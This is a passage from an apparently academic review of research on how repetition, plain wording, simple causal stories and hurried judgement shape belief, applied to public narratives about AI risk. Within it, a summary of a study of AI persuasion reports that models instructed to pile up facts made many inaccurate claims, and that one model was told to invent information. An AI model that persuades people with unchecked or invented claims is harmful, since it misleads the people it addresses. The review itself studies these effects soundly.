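People who follow the news may have heard the extinction story dozens of times, so we need to know the effect of many repetitions, not just one. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times in one sitting. A week later, they asked the same people to rate how true these statements and some new ones were, on a scale from 1 to 6.

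| Times shown | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first showing added 0.62 points, the next eight added 0.52 between them, and the last eighteen added only 0.09. Hassan and Barber conclude that the gain is logarithmic. If $n$ is the number of showings, the rating follows

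$$\text{rating} = a + b\,\ln(n+1)$$

so that every doubling of $n+1$ adds the same amount. This fitted the data better than a straight line did, but the real curve may flatten even sooner. Going from 9 showings to 18 nearly doubles $n+1$ and should have added almost as much as the first showing. In fact the average fell slightly.

The participants were few and unusually patient. The first session of the second experiment lasted over an hour, and only 57 of the 151 people who agreed to take part finished both sessions and passed the attention checks. All the statements were true, and nobody was trying to persuade anyone. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier study by Koch and Zerback in which people read the same claim about microcredit up to seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect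 an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less. A politician who repeats one line about China in every interview may lose trust in the same way.

If the curve holds for stories about AI, the first few tellings help a story most, and another telling adds very little once everybody has heard it. Repetition would then help a new story catch up with an old one.

The gain also fades. *The Trajectory of Truth* is a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected their data. The 567 British adults in the analysis first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic. They then rated different sets of old and new statements immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, so no statement got a second boost from an earlier test. On a seven-point scale, old statements scored higher than new ones by 0.68 points at first, then by 0.39, 0.27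 and finally 0.14, about a fifth of the original advantage.

Ye and colleagues found no such steady decline across studies, but *The Trajectory of Truth* is the better test because the same people rated comparable statements at every delay. Its exact figures may not carry over to other material. A week after seeing statements once, Hassan and Barber's participants still rated them 0.51 or 0.62 points truer than new ones. That difference was about twice as large as the British participants', even though the scale was shorter.

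These results suggest that a claim that is repeated widely in the news for one week and then disappears would keep little of its advantage a month later. A campaign that keeps repeating the claim might renew that advantage, but neither experiment tested repetitions spread over months.

### Judging a claim at first contact

In both of these experiments, participants did something other than judge the truth of what they read. The result can be very different when people consider the truth of a statement from the start. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, using claims about products from invented brands. In the first experiment, 527 people in a German online panel read 60 claims, each labelled as advertising or as the result of a scientific study, or left without a source. After about a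 minute of arithmetic, they rated the truth of those 60 claims and 60 new ones, and the old claims seemed truer to them.

The second experiment, with 519 new participants, was the same except that participants also rated the truth of each claim when they first saw it. This time they rated repeated and new claims as about equally true. Because these were separate experiments, Bell and colleagues did not randomly assign people to read or to judge, but the participants came from the same panel and saw the same material. The pooled effect of only 0.10 for studies with a truth judgement at first reading supports their result.

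The brands were invented, so knowledge cannot explain why the effect disappeared. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their verdict along with the claim and use it later instead of relying on ease. Consistent with this, participants who had judged the claims when they first saw them still rated the advertising claims slightly lower in the test. Participants who had only read the claims gave the advertising label hardly any weight. A technology company's assurance that its AI is safe is much like an advertisement, and a reader who skims it may later believe it almost as much as a finding from an independent study.

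Bell and colleagues also varied the share of claims that were advertising, with 60% for some participants and 20% for others. This did not change the effect of repetition, which seems to conflict with Orchinik and colleagues' finding that repetition had less effect on people who saw mostly false headlines. But an advertisement is biased without necessarily being false, and Bell's participants had no way to check whether one was false. Many claims about future AI may also be biased, and their audience can't check them either.

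The protection may not last. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, in which participants also judged whether claims were true when they first saw them. Repetition did not make the claims more believable after ten minutes, but it did after a week, perhaps because participants had forgotten their verdicts. A legislator who carefully weighs a witness's claim during a hearing could still find it more believable at a vote weeks later because it is familiar.

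### Climate claims as the closest comparison

Ye and colleagues describe materials that include trivia, general knowledge, news headlines, conspiracy theories, political claims, advertisements and meaningless sentences. They mention no claims about AI. Most of the statements were also isolated facts that participants had no reason to care about, whereas many people have already taken a side in the public dispute over AI risk.

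Climate change is a closer match. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024), by Jiang and three colleagues, reports two online experiments with people in the United States. Participants saw each claim for eight seconds. Some claims fit the views of climate scientists, some fit those of climate sceptics, and some were about the weather. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, participants rated the truth of these claims and new ones on a six-point scale, with higher scores meaning truer. The main analyses covered only people who accept climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

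These participants believed the scientists' claims more than the sceptical ones. But reading a sceptical claim once before raised its average rating from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second. The average rating of scientists' claims rose from 3.57 to 4.32 and from 3.70 to 4.56. In the second experiment, participants rated sceptical claims they had read once before about as highly as scientists' claims they had never seen.

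The second experiment also sorted participants by how worried they were about the climate. Repetition still raised ratings among the 36 most worried, classed as "Alarmed" in the survey, who rated new sceptical claims at 2.97 and repeated ones at 3.50. Jiang and colleagues estimated a 61% chance that a repeated sceptical claim would score higher than a new one in this group, almost the same as the 60% implied by the pooled effect for all kinds of statement.

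It might still have given them some protection. Jiang and colleagues found no reliable difference in gains between the two kinds of claim, but in both experiments the scientists' claims gained about a quarter of a point more. With samples this small, they could easily have missed a real difference.

The experiments have other limitations. The researchers told participants that they would be reading trivia, so some may have taken the claims for facts. Half of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were true, so believing those more was not a mistake. The test came only 15 minutes after the first reading, when the effect of repetition is still strong. No group saw only one side's claims, so the experiments cannot show whether repetition changed anyone's overall view of climate change.

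The closest parallel in AI would be someone who worries about extinction and keeps hearing that the danger is hype. The climate results suggest that this person would find that claim somewhat more believable each of the first few times they heard it, but would still believe the warning more. The results are much weaker evidence on whether repeated warnings would persuade people who dismiss the danger, because very few climate sceptics took part. Opinions about AI are also newer than opinions about the climate and may be easier to change.

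### Whether knowledge protects

People can accept climate science without knowing that a particular claim is false. The best-known evidence on whether such knowledge protects against repetition comes from Fazio and colleagues, who found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what participants already knew. One such statement was that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Most people who know that the cheetah is the fastest will still reject it, but this evidence suggests they will do so a little less firmly the second time they see it.

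Psychologists are still studying whether knowledge protects people against repeated false claims. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, published online in December 2025, revisits the work of Fazio and colleagues and their model, in which fluency dominates. The answer matters more for experts than for the public. An engineer who has tested an AI model's behaviour may have knowledge that could protect them against a false claim about it. Most voters and legislators lack that knowledge, so even if it offers complete protection, they would first have to get it from someone else.

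Extreme implausibility could protect people from repetition in a different way. Ye and colleagues report that repetition does not consistently make extremely implausible statements seem truer, although Hassan and Barber cite a study in which it did so even for the claim that the earth is a perfect square. Part of the difficulty is measurement, because if nearly everyone gives a statement the lowest possible rating, the scale may not capture a slight drop in their disbelief. Someone who finds AI extinction as absurd as a square earth may show no change after hearing about it a second time, while someone who merely thinks it unlikely has more room to raise their rating.

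### Claims that follow from other claims

Reading a claim may also make people more willing to believe things that follow from it, even if they have never read them. Mikell and Powell found this in the three experiments described earlier, using statements that participants had to infer. For example, reading the false claim that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 made people more inclined to believe that it took place during both world wars.

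The shifts were small. Mikell and Powell ran one analysis that counted each answer simply as true or false. It estimated that reading a related statement would raise the chance of a "true" judgement from 50% to about 57% in the first two experiments and 53% in the third. In the third experiment, they took the most care to remind participants that the statements might be false, and its result in this analysis was also compatible with no effect. The main analysis, which used the full six-point scale, found an effect in all three experiments, but only barely in the first and third.

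The first experiment complicates the hopeful result from Bell and colleagues. Participants took a quiz in which they judged each statement true or false when they first saw it. As in Bell's study, these statements later seemed no truer than new ones in the main comparison. But participants' ratings of the implied statements still shifted. Some may have been trying to stay consistent with their earlier answers, so Mikell and Powell removed the truth judgement from the second experiment. The shift was larger there, so consistency can't be the whole explanation.

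If these results carry over to AI, someone who has read that AI only does what its programmers tell it to would be slightly less likely to believe a later report that a model ignored its instructions.

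## Laboratory experiments on easy wording, simple explanations and hurried judgement

Repetition cannot help a story that people are hearing for the first time. Such a story may still beat its rivals because it uses easy words, names few causes, or is judged in a hurry. Psychologists and economists have tested all three explanations in experiments, mostly on topics other than AI. The results are less consistent than those on repetition, and some well-known findings have not held up.

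### Jargon and perceived risk

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, tested the effect of wording using technologies close to AI. They gave 650 American adults three short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Each paragraph introduced the technology, explained how it worked and described possible risks. Some participants, chosen at random, read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read plainer versions. We Rep STEM quotes a line from the technical version about robots: "This system works because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction."

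The plain versions of the paragraphs averaged 5.27 on a seven-point scale of how easy they were to process, and the technical ones averaged 4.57, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Some participants could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term, but this made no reliable difference. Unfamiliar words may put readers off even when an explanation is available. Bullock and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the text. One of their questions about ease also asked whether the terms felt familiar, and technical terms would lower that score almost automatically.

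The effects on perceived risk and support for the technologies are much less certain. Bullock and colleagues propose that jargon makes a text harder to process, that the difficulty makes readers resist the message, and that resistance makes the technology seem riskier. They estimate the effect of plain wording by multiplying the strengths of these three links:

$$0.73 \times (-0.30) \times 0.51 \approx -0.11$$

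Plain wording raised ease by 0.73 points in this analysis. Each extra point of ease went with 0.30 points less resistance, and each point of resistance went with 0.51 points more perceived risk. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate that plain wording would lower perceived risk by about 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. By the same method, it would raise support by 0.08 points.

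Random assignment supports only the first link. The other two are correlations between answers from the same people, and someone who already distrusts self-driving cars might both resist the paragraph and call the cars dangerous. Participants also rated the risks before they answered the questions about resistance, which is the wrong order if resistance is supposed to be the cause. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge they cannot be sure the links are causal. They report only these indirect effects, not whether readers of the technical versions saw more risk overall.

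*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports that jargon also lowered people's interest in science and their sense of understanding it. These results seem to come from the same 650 people, so they aren't a second test. *Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) describes a separate experiment with 393 people, in which jargon made messages about flood risk and emergency policy less persuasive but made no difference to messages about COVID-19, then an urgent concern. People who consider AI a remote problem may give up on a technical warning that worried people would read anyway.

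If jargon does make a technology seem riskier, plain wording should help reassurances more than warnings. It would make both kinds of message more persuasive, but it would also make the technology seem a little safer, which works against the purpose of a warning.

### Readable science and confident readers

The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues have studied a different consequence of plain wording, which they call the easiness effect. When lay readers find a scientific text easy to understand, they tend to agree with it more and to trust their own judgement of it.

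Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes one of their experiments. Seventy-three Germans imagined that a friend had asked them about a medical claim, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They read four real articles, two written for experts and two from the popular press, without knowing the sources. Both kinds of article made the claims more believable, the popular ones more so. After reading the popular articles, participants also felt surer of their understanding and were less inclined to consult an expert. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the researchers' suggestion that a simplified account may leave readers feeling they have a nearly complete picture.

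Popular and specialist articles differ in more than their vocabulary, so this experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Chemistry World was also unconvinced in *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era*, citing the small sample, the moderate effect and psychology's record of findings that fail to replicate.

In a later experiment that controlled the text more closely, *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer and colleagues (2021) recruited 43 German students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two attributed climate change to human activities, such as cutting down forests, and two to natural causes, such as changes in the sun. One text of each kind used many technical terms in its supporting argument, and the other used everyday words.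 The main claim was always in plain language, so students could tell equally well in every text whether they agreed with it.

The students' agreement averaged 4.40 out of 7 after easy texts and 3.87 after difficult ones. After easy texts, they also rated the writer as more credible (4.33 compared with 3.49), trusted their own judgement more (3.95 compared with 3.28) and were slightly less inclined to consult an expert (4.28 compared with 4.63). But easy wording had a reliable effect only when the text supported what the students already believed. It did not make them more willing to accept that the sun was to blame.

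The experiment had 43 students, so it could easily have missed a small effect on unwelcome claims. The evidence that agreement depended on prior belief was also borderline. Scharrer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Goldberg and Carmichael in which simple language made people more favourable to policies that fitted their politics and less favourable to policies that went against their politics. They point out that simple language may have helped those readers recognise which side a policy was on. In either case, easy wording would strengthen existing opinions about AI rather than change them. A clearly written bill to pause AI development might please supporters of a pause and annoy its opponents more than a vague one.

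When the students explained their judgements, about a third of those who had read a difficult text mentioned that it was hard to follow, but few of those who had read an easy text mentioned that it was clear. This is some evidence that people notice difficulty more readily than ease, and it fits the fluency account's idea that ease can influence people without their realising it.

*A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) extends this research to video. 179 students at German-language universities watched four animated summaries of psychology studies, each about two minutes long. The narration used either the original scientific abstracts or versions written for lay readers. Viewers rated the lay versions as more credible (5.16 versus 4.56 out of 7) and felt more confident that they could evaluate the research after watching them (3.52 versus 3.11). The lay versions did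 not reliably make viewers more willing to make a decision without further information, or to like, share or comment on the videos. Simplifying a story's wording may therefore make it more believable without making it spread further.

Some of the students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the easiness effect and how to counter it, but it had no measurable effect on their ratings. Explaining the illusory truth effect worked better in the experiment by Nadarevic and Aßfalg. People may find it easier to discount a claim they remember seeing than to judge how much of a text's appeal comes from its clarity.

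The largest test gives less support to easy wording. In *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues report a preregistered experiment in which 1,467 lay readers each read four short research summaries. They varied how easy the summaries were to read and how scientific they seemed. They found that a scientific style, which can include references and details of method, made the summaries seem more trustworthy, but easier text did not. The statement on AI extinction may similarly have gained trust from its official-sounding wording and eminent signatories.

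By contrast, PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists* describes an experiment in which 274 Americans read research summaries written by people and by ChatGPT, and trusted the scientists more after reading ChatGPT's simpler versions. The preregistered experiment deserves more weight because it had over five times as many participants and varied ease separately from scientific style. Plain words probably make readers feel more able to judge a subject, but their effect on trust seems to depend on the text.

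### Forms of ease that have not held up

Other claims about easy wording have held up less well. In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported that statements seem truer in concrete language than in abstract language. For example, "the company fired 300 clerks" is more concrete than "the company was responsible for the dismissal of 300 clerks". In *Dispelling illusions of truth* (2021), Henderson tried to replicate the finding in two preregistered experiments. Neither showed an effect larger than the smallest she had judged worth caring about. Hansen had helped plan the experiments, so a careless replication is unlikely to explain the result. Henderson thinks there is now good reason to doubt that the effect exists, and to be sceptical of other effects that depend on subtle changes to a statement.

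Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to make AI risk "concrete" by talking about harms other than extinction. Henderson changed the wording of a claim but not the claim itself, so Henderson's results do not show whether campaigners should follow that advice.

Another well-known claim is that things with difficult names seem dangerous. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky* (Song and Schwarz, 2009) reports three studies. In the first two, people rated supposed food additives as more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce, apparently because these substances seemed newer to them. In the third, people thought amusement-park rides with difficult names were more likely to make them sick, but also more exciting. If this held generally, an AI system's name could affect how safe people thought it was.

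In 2017, however, Bahník and Vranka reported that the effect did not carry over to new sets of names. A few invented names can differ in many ways besides how hard they are to say, and adding participants does not remove those differences. The original result may therefore depend on the particular names used. This also weakens Bullock and colleagues' explanation for the effect of jargon, since they relied on Song and Schwarz for the idea that difficult and unfamiliar things feel unsafe.

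A third claim is that hard-to-read type makes people think more carefully. In a famous experiment, students solved more trick arithmetic problems when the type was hard to read. Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined its data with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the share of problems people solved. The difficult type slowed readers slightly but did not seem to make them reason better, so printing a glib story about AI in such type would probably not protect readers from it.

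In Schmidt's experiments, described earlier, simpler syntax also did not make statements seem truer. Of the forms of ease tested in the experiments in this section, plain vocabulary has the best support, mainly for its effect on readers' confidence. The evidence for concrete phrasing, pronounceable names and legible type is too weak to support them as explanations for why one AI story would beat another.

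### One cause or several

In 2007 the psychologist Tania Lombrozo published the best-known experiments on explanations with few causes. She asked people to explain a patient's symptoms with either one disease that caused them all or two separate diseases. People preferred the single disease when other things were equal, and often even when two were more likely.

Preferring one cause is often sensible, because coincidences are rare. Suppose disease A causes one symptom, disease B causes another, and disease C causes both. If A and B are independent and each affects one person in 100, only one person in 10,000 has both. C is then the better explanation for the two symptoms unless it is rarer than that. But if A and B each affect one person in ten, one in 100 has both. If C affects one in 200, the two-disease explanation is about twice as likely.

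Lombrozo's participants behaved as if a simple explanation started with an advantage. We can write their rule roughly as follows, where $k$ is the size of the advantage:

$$\text{choose two causes only if}\quad \frac{P(A)\,P(B)}{P(C)} > k$$

Someone with no preference for simpler explanations would have $k = 1$. Someone with $k = 3$ would still choose the single disease in the second example, although it is only half as likely. These values are illustrative, but Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionate evidence before they chose the more complex explanation. They chose it more readily when the information clearly showed that it was more likely. The preference therefore matters most when people don't have clear probabilities, as is usual with claims about AI.

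She also found that people who committed to a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its cause was. A voter who blames AI for a local firm's job cuts, when a merger and high interest rates are the more likely causes, might overestimate how many jobs AI is destroying elsewhere.

People do not always prefer fewer causes, though. In 2017, Zemla and colleagues studied explanations people had written online to answer everyday questions, many of them from a forum where users ask for simple answers. Readers tended to prefer those with more causal mechanisms, perhaps because these made the outcome seem inevitable. Lombrozo's participants had only a few symptoms to explain, and one disease covered them all, whereas a one-line answer to a real question may leave too much unexplained.

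This could be a weakness of the extinction story in its shortest form, since someone who cannot imagine how it would happen may dismiss it. Adding steps can make the story more convincing even as it makes the described course of events less likely. If a disaster requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is only

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

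An AI disaster of any kind must be at least as likely as one that happens by a particular route. A listener who finds the detailed story more probable has confused a satisfying explanation with a likely one. Reassuring stories have the same problem, because "companies will find the flaws, regulators will act and the systems will obey" also requires several things to go right.

### Stories that fit a correlation

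A causal story can mislead even when every fact in it is true. Charles and Kendall (2023), in *Causal Narratives*, give the example of a parent who hears that social media makes teenagers depressed. Depressed teenagers do use it more, the parent notices, so a ban seems likely to help. But suppose that depression is what drives teenagers to social media:

$$\text{ban} \rightarrow \text{social media use} \leftarrow \text{depression}$$

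A ban would then reduce their use of social media without making them any happier. The parent instead believes in this chain:

$$\text{ban} \rightarrow \text{social media use} \rightarrow \text{depression}$$

The correlation between social media use and depression is the same whichever one causes the other. Charles and Kendall only suppose that depression causes social media use, and their example doesn't show that social media is harmless.

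To test such stories without interference from people's existing opinions, they gave participants small sets of data with neutral labels. One set had four equally likely rows:

| Action | Middle variable | Outcome (1 is good) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The good outcome followed each action half the time, so the choice of action did not affect the outcome. Participants chose how often to take each action. They earned more for good outcomes but were penalized for moving away from an even split, so the best choice was to take each action half the time.

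Some participants read a "lever" story. It pointed out that the middle variable is 1 only after action 1, and that whenever it is 1 the outcome is good. It then recommended action 1. Both observations are true, but they suggest a chain in which the action changes the middle variable, which then changes the outcome. Somebody who believes in this chain will look at the outcomes for each value of the middle variable. The outcome is always good when that variable is 1, and good in one row out of three when it is 0. They will therefore work out the chance of a good outcome as

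$$\text{after action 1: } \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac23, \qquad \text{after action 0: } \tfrac13$$

The real chance is one half in each case. This mistaken calculation is the one that economic theories of such stories predict.

A "threat" story used the same data to support the opposite choice. It was based on the fact that when the middle variable is 0, action 1 always ends badly, while action 0 can still succeed. Both stories moved people's choices in the predicted directions, though by less than the theory implied.

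In a second set of experiments, the action did affect the outcome. The lever story still swayed people, even though it now recommended the action worse for them. The threat story had only small effects.

Charles and Kendall illustrate the two types with arguments about guns, but the race with China fits them equally well. In a threat story, Chinese AI endangers the United States and American AI will counteract it. In a lever story, American AI drives China to build faster, which makes everyone less safe. We can't safely conclude from the experiment that opponents of the race will win, because most voters already have opinions about China, while participants had none about the neutral labels.

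A bare recommendation to choose action 1 worked almost as well as the lever story. Charles and Kendall found that the recommendation led people to notice the pattern in the data and supply the story themselves. A slogan like "AI is taking our jobs" might work this way on someone who has seen a firm buy AI software and then lay off staff.

People who saw two competing stories mostly made choices between those that each story would have produced alone. They also compromised when they saw a misleading story beside an accurate account of the data, even though the accurate account included the best choice. A misleading AI story may therefore still have some influence on people after they see a correction.

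People also invented misleading stories when they had no reason to deceive. Charles and Kendall asked some participants to write advice for later ones and paid them by how often readers found it helpful. Sound advice was most common, but some people wrote causal stories, usually of the lever type, and acted on these stories themselves. Readers rated the lever stories helpful more often than any other kind of advice.

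### Judging in a hurry

People might also favour simple stories because they don't have time to think of objections. In the main experiment on hurried judgement of news, published in 2020, Bago, Rand and Pennycook showed 1,635 Americans true and false political headlines. Some participants first judged each headline quickly while trying to remember a visual pattern, which left them less attention for the headline. They could then think again and change their answer. Others gave one answer with no time limit or distraction.

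People believed false headlines more in their first, hurried answers than after they had time to think. Their belief in true headlines hardly changed. Extra thought did not make people more partisan, although some psychologists had expected it to, on the theory that people reason mainly to defend their side.

In 2022, Sultan and colleagues also compared judgements of headlines with and without time pressure. Hurried participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but they were not more inclined overall to call headlines true. Suppose a reader who has time accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. If hurrying raises only the second figure, to 36%, the reader has become more gullible, as in the experiment by Bago and colleagues. If the reader instead accepts 64% of true headlines and 36% of false ones, they make more mistakes of both kinds but still accept half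 of all headlines in an even mix, which is closer to what Sultan and colleagues found.

Both experiments suggest that hurry makes people worse at telling false headlines from true ones. The researchers did not vary how many causes or steps the claims had, so neither experiment shows that hurry favours simple stories over complicated ones. Hurry also does not seem to increase the effect of familiarity. Familiarity influenced people in Sultan's experiment with or without time pressure, and the pooled studies of repetition found no reliable difference between quick and unhurried judgements.

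Extra time helps when people know something that could correct their first impression. A reader might realise after a few seconds that a politician would never have said what a headline claims, but is unlikely to work out in that time whether an advanced AI system would resist shutdown. These experiments also didn't test the kind of hurry legislators face, which is usually having half an hour for a subject that needs a week.

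### When more information persuades

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found that speakers who pile up facts can do well, which would be surprising if people simply preferred short and simple messages. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults either talked with one of 19 AI models or served in comparison groups. The models tried to persuade each person they talked with on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

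The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values or to provide facts and evidence. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group. Those told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than with any other instruction. Those told to appeal to moral values moved it less than those told only to be persuasive.

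Models tended to be more persuasive under instructions that elicited more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but its plausible range ran from 0.09 to 0.99. This does not prove that the number of claims made the difference, because the researchers randomly assigned only the instructions. A model that concentrates on evidence may also sound calmer or more expert, which could itself make it more persuasive.

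The extra information was often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. However, the false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may have come from producing so many claims so quickly.

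These results are compatible with a preference for simplicity, because a message can contain many facts and still have a simple structure. Twenty-five claims about layoffs may all support the conclusion that AI is taking people's jobs. Each can be a short sentence in everyday words, and the listener doesn't have to remember them all or work out how they fit together. An argument with only four claims is harder to follow if each claim depends on the one before it. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, but not the causes or steps in an argument.

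The setting also gave long messages an advantage they rarely have. Participants were paid and had agreed to talk, so the models did not have to compete with other news for their attention. The models could also respond to what each person had just said. Outside an experiment, a short message may be the only kind people read to the end. Even in the study, a fixed 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as a conversation with the same model.

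Facts may persuade some people by informing them and others merely because there are a lot of them. Participants who talked to more persuasive models tended to say they had learned more, which fits either explanation. The second would resemble Jonas and colleagues' finding that readers trusted summaries that looked scientific. It would also help explain why models that got so many facts wrong still persuaded people, since few participants could check the claims during the conversation. A campaigner on either side of the AI debate could do the same by supporting one simple conclusion with more facts than the audience has time to check.

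## Randomised survey experiments on stories about AI

Most of the experiments described so far used trivia, medical claims or invented brands. Researchers have also run survey experiments with stories about AI, and some of these stories change people's answers, at least for a few minutes. The size of the change varies widely, and ease and familiarity are only two of the possible reasons.

### One sentence or a whole article

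*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a single sentence about AI could change opinion in a nationally representative American survey. Some participants read that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. Others read that it can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Some also saw pictures, including frightening AIs from films. Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read the warning, 59% among those who read the positive sentence and 58% among those who read neither. These small differences suggest that short statements have no special power over opinion.

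A survey experiment from May 2024 used longer texts and found larger effects. It assigned American adults to read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a matching article on its risks, or only a definition of AI. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. Participants rated how good AI's effects would be on these areas and on quality of life, using a seven-point scale. The benefits article raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the risks article lowered it by 0.80. The benefits article also raised support for developing AI further by 0.24 points, while the risks article lowered it by 0.67. Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points after the risks article but did not reliably change after the benefits article.

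Comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of length, because ChatGPT came out between them and the articles gave readers many more reasons than the sentences did. The 2024 survey also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. The control group had no article, so this rule removed people only from the other two groups, and the three groups may no longer have been comparable. Even so, the results give no sign that one alarming sentence has more effect than a detailed article.

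A text about a single issue can also have a large effect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), 2,142 Americans read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, one about its environmental harms, or nothing. They then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, or about 10% and 15% of the scale.

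Half the readers of each text learned that it came from a scientist, and the other half that it came from a news outlet. The source made almost no difference. Both are fairly respectable, though, so the result does not show that people would believe a technology company's press office just as readily.

The negative text also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, although it was only about energy and emissions. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5.4 points, less than a fifth of the change in beliefs. The control group already supported regulation fairly strongly, at 42 on the same kind of scale, which may have left less room for a rise.

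Participants who read any of the texts felt about 4 to 5 points out of 100 less informed about AI and the environment than those who read nothing. By contrast, in the experiments on readable science described earlier, easy texts made people more confident in their own judgement. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that their participants had not previously tried to reconcile AI's energy use with the energy it might save. A short text may therefore make people less confident when it raises a question they had not considered.

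In both of these experiments, the story of danger changed beliefs about AI's effects more than the story of benefit did. Each experiment had only one basic text of each kind, so this may reflect a better-written warning rather than a general advantage of fear over hope. The texts in the environmental experiment also differed in scope. The positive one concentrated on saving energy in buildings, while the negative one was about AI technologies more generally. The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while the negative text lowered it by 6.3. Brodeur and colleagues think the difference in scope may explain why the positive text had the larger effect on this measure. Only the positive text reliably increased people's interest in AI-enabled household appliances.

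### Extinction headlines and the distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Some of its supporters add that this suits technology companies. An older version of the worry is that misguided fears send money and effort in the wrong direction. Hoes and Gilardi designed their three studies to test whether people who read about extinction become less concerned about present harms.

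Hoes and Gilardi ran the studies between February and June 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The main question in the first study was how likely participants thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this mixed several things together, so they added separate questions about how likely the problem was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

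The rise of 0.25 to 0.28 points in AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe, described earlier, is about 6 to 7% of the five-point scale's range. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, only about 3% of the range. That rise was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

The table shows how the same headlines changed participants' ratings of present harms. The adjusted $p$-value is roughly the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the many tests.

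| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, whereas distraction would make them negative, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The impact rating in the second study is the one negative estimate. People in that study who had read about extinction thought present harms were somewhat more likely but less serious, perhaps because biased software seemed minor by comparison.

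The third study did not repeat this result. Its unadjusted $p$-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the plausible range for the effect on impact is

$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.15 \approx -0.18 \text{ to } 0.40$$

A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range. The third study also had more participants, and each rated every statement, whereas participants in the second rated one statement of each kind. Even if we weight the two studies equally, the average fall is about 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale. The evidence on individuals' attitudes is therefore mostly against the distraction hypothesis.

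In the third study, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. They rated the two as roughly equal in impact, which is odd if they were imagining the end of humanity. They may have struggled to place such an event on a ten-point scale.

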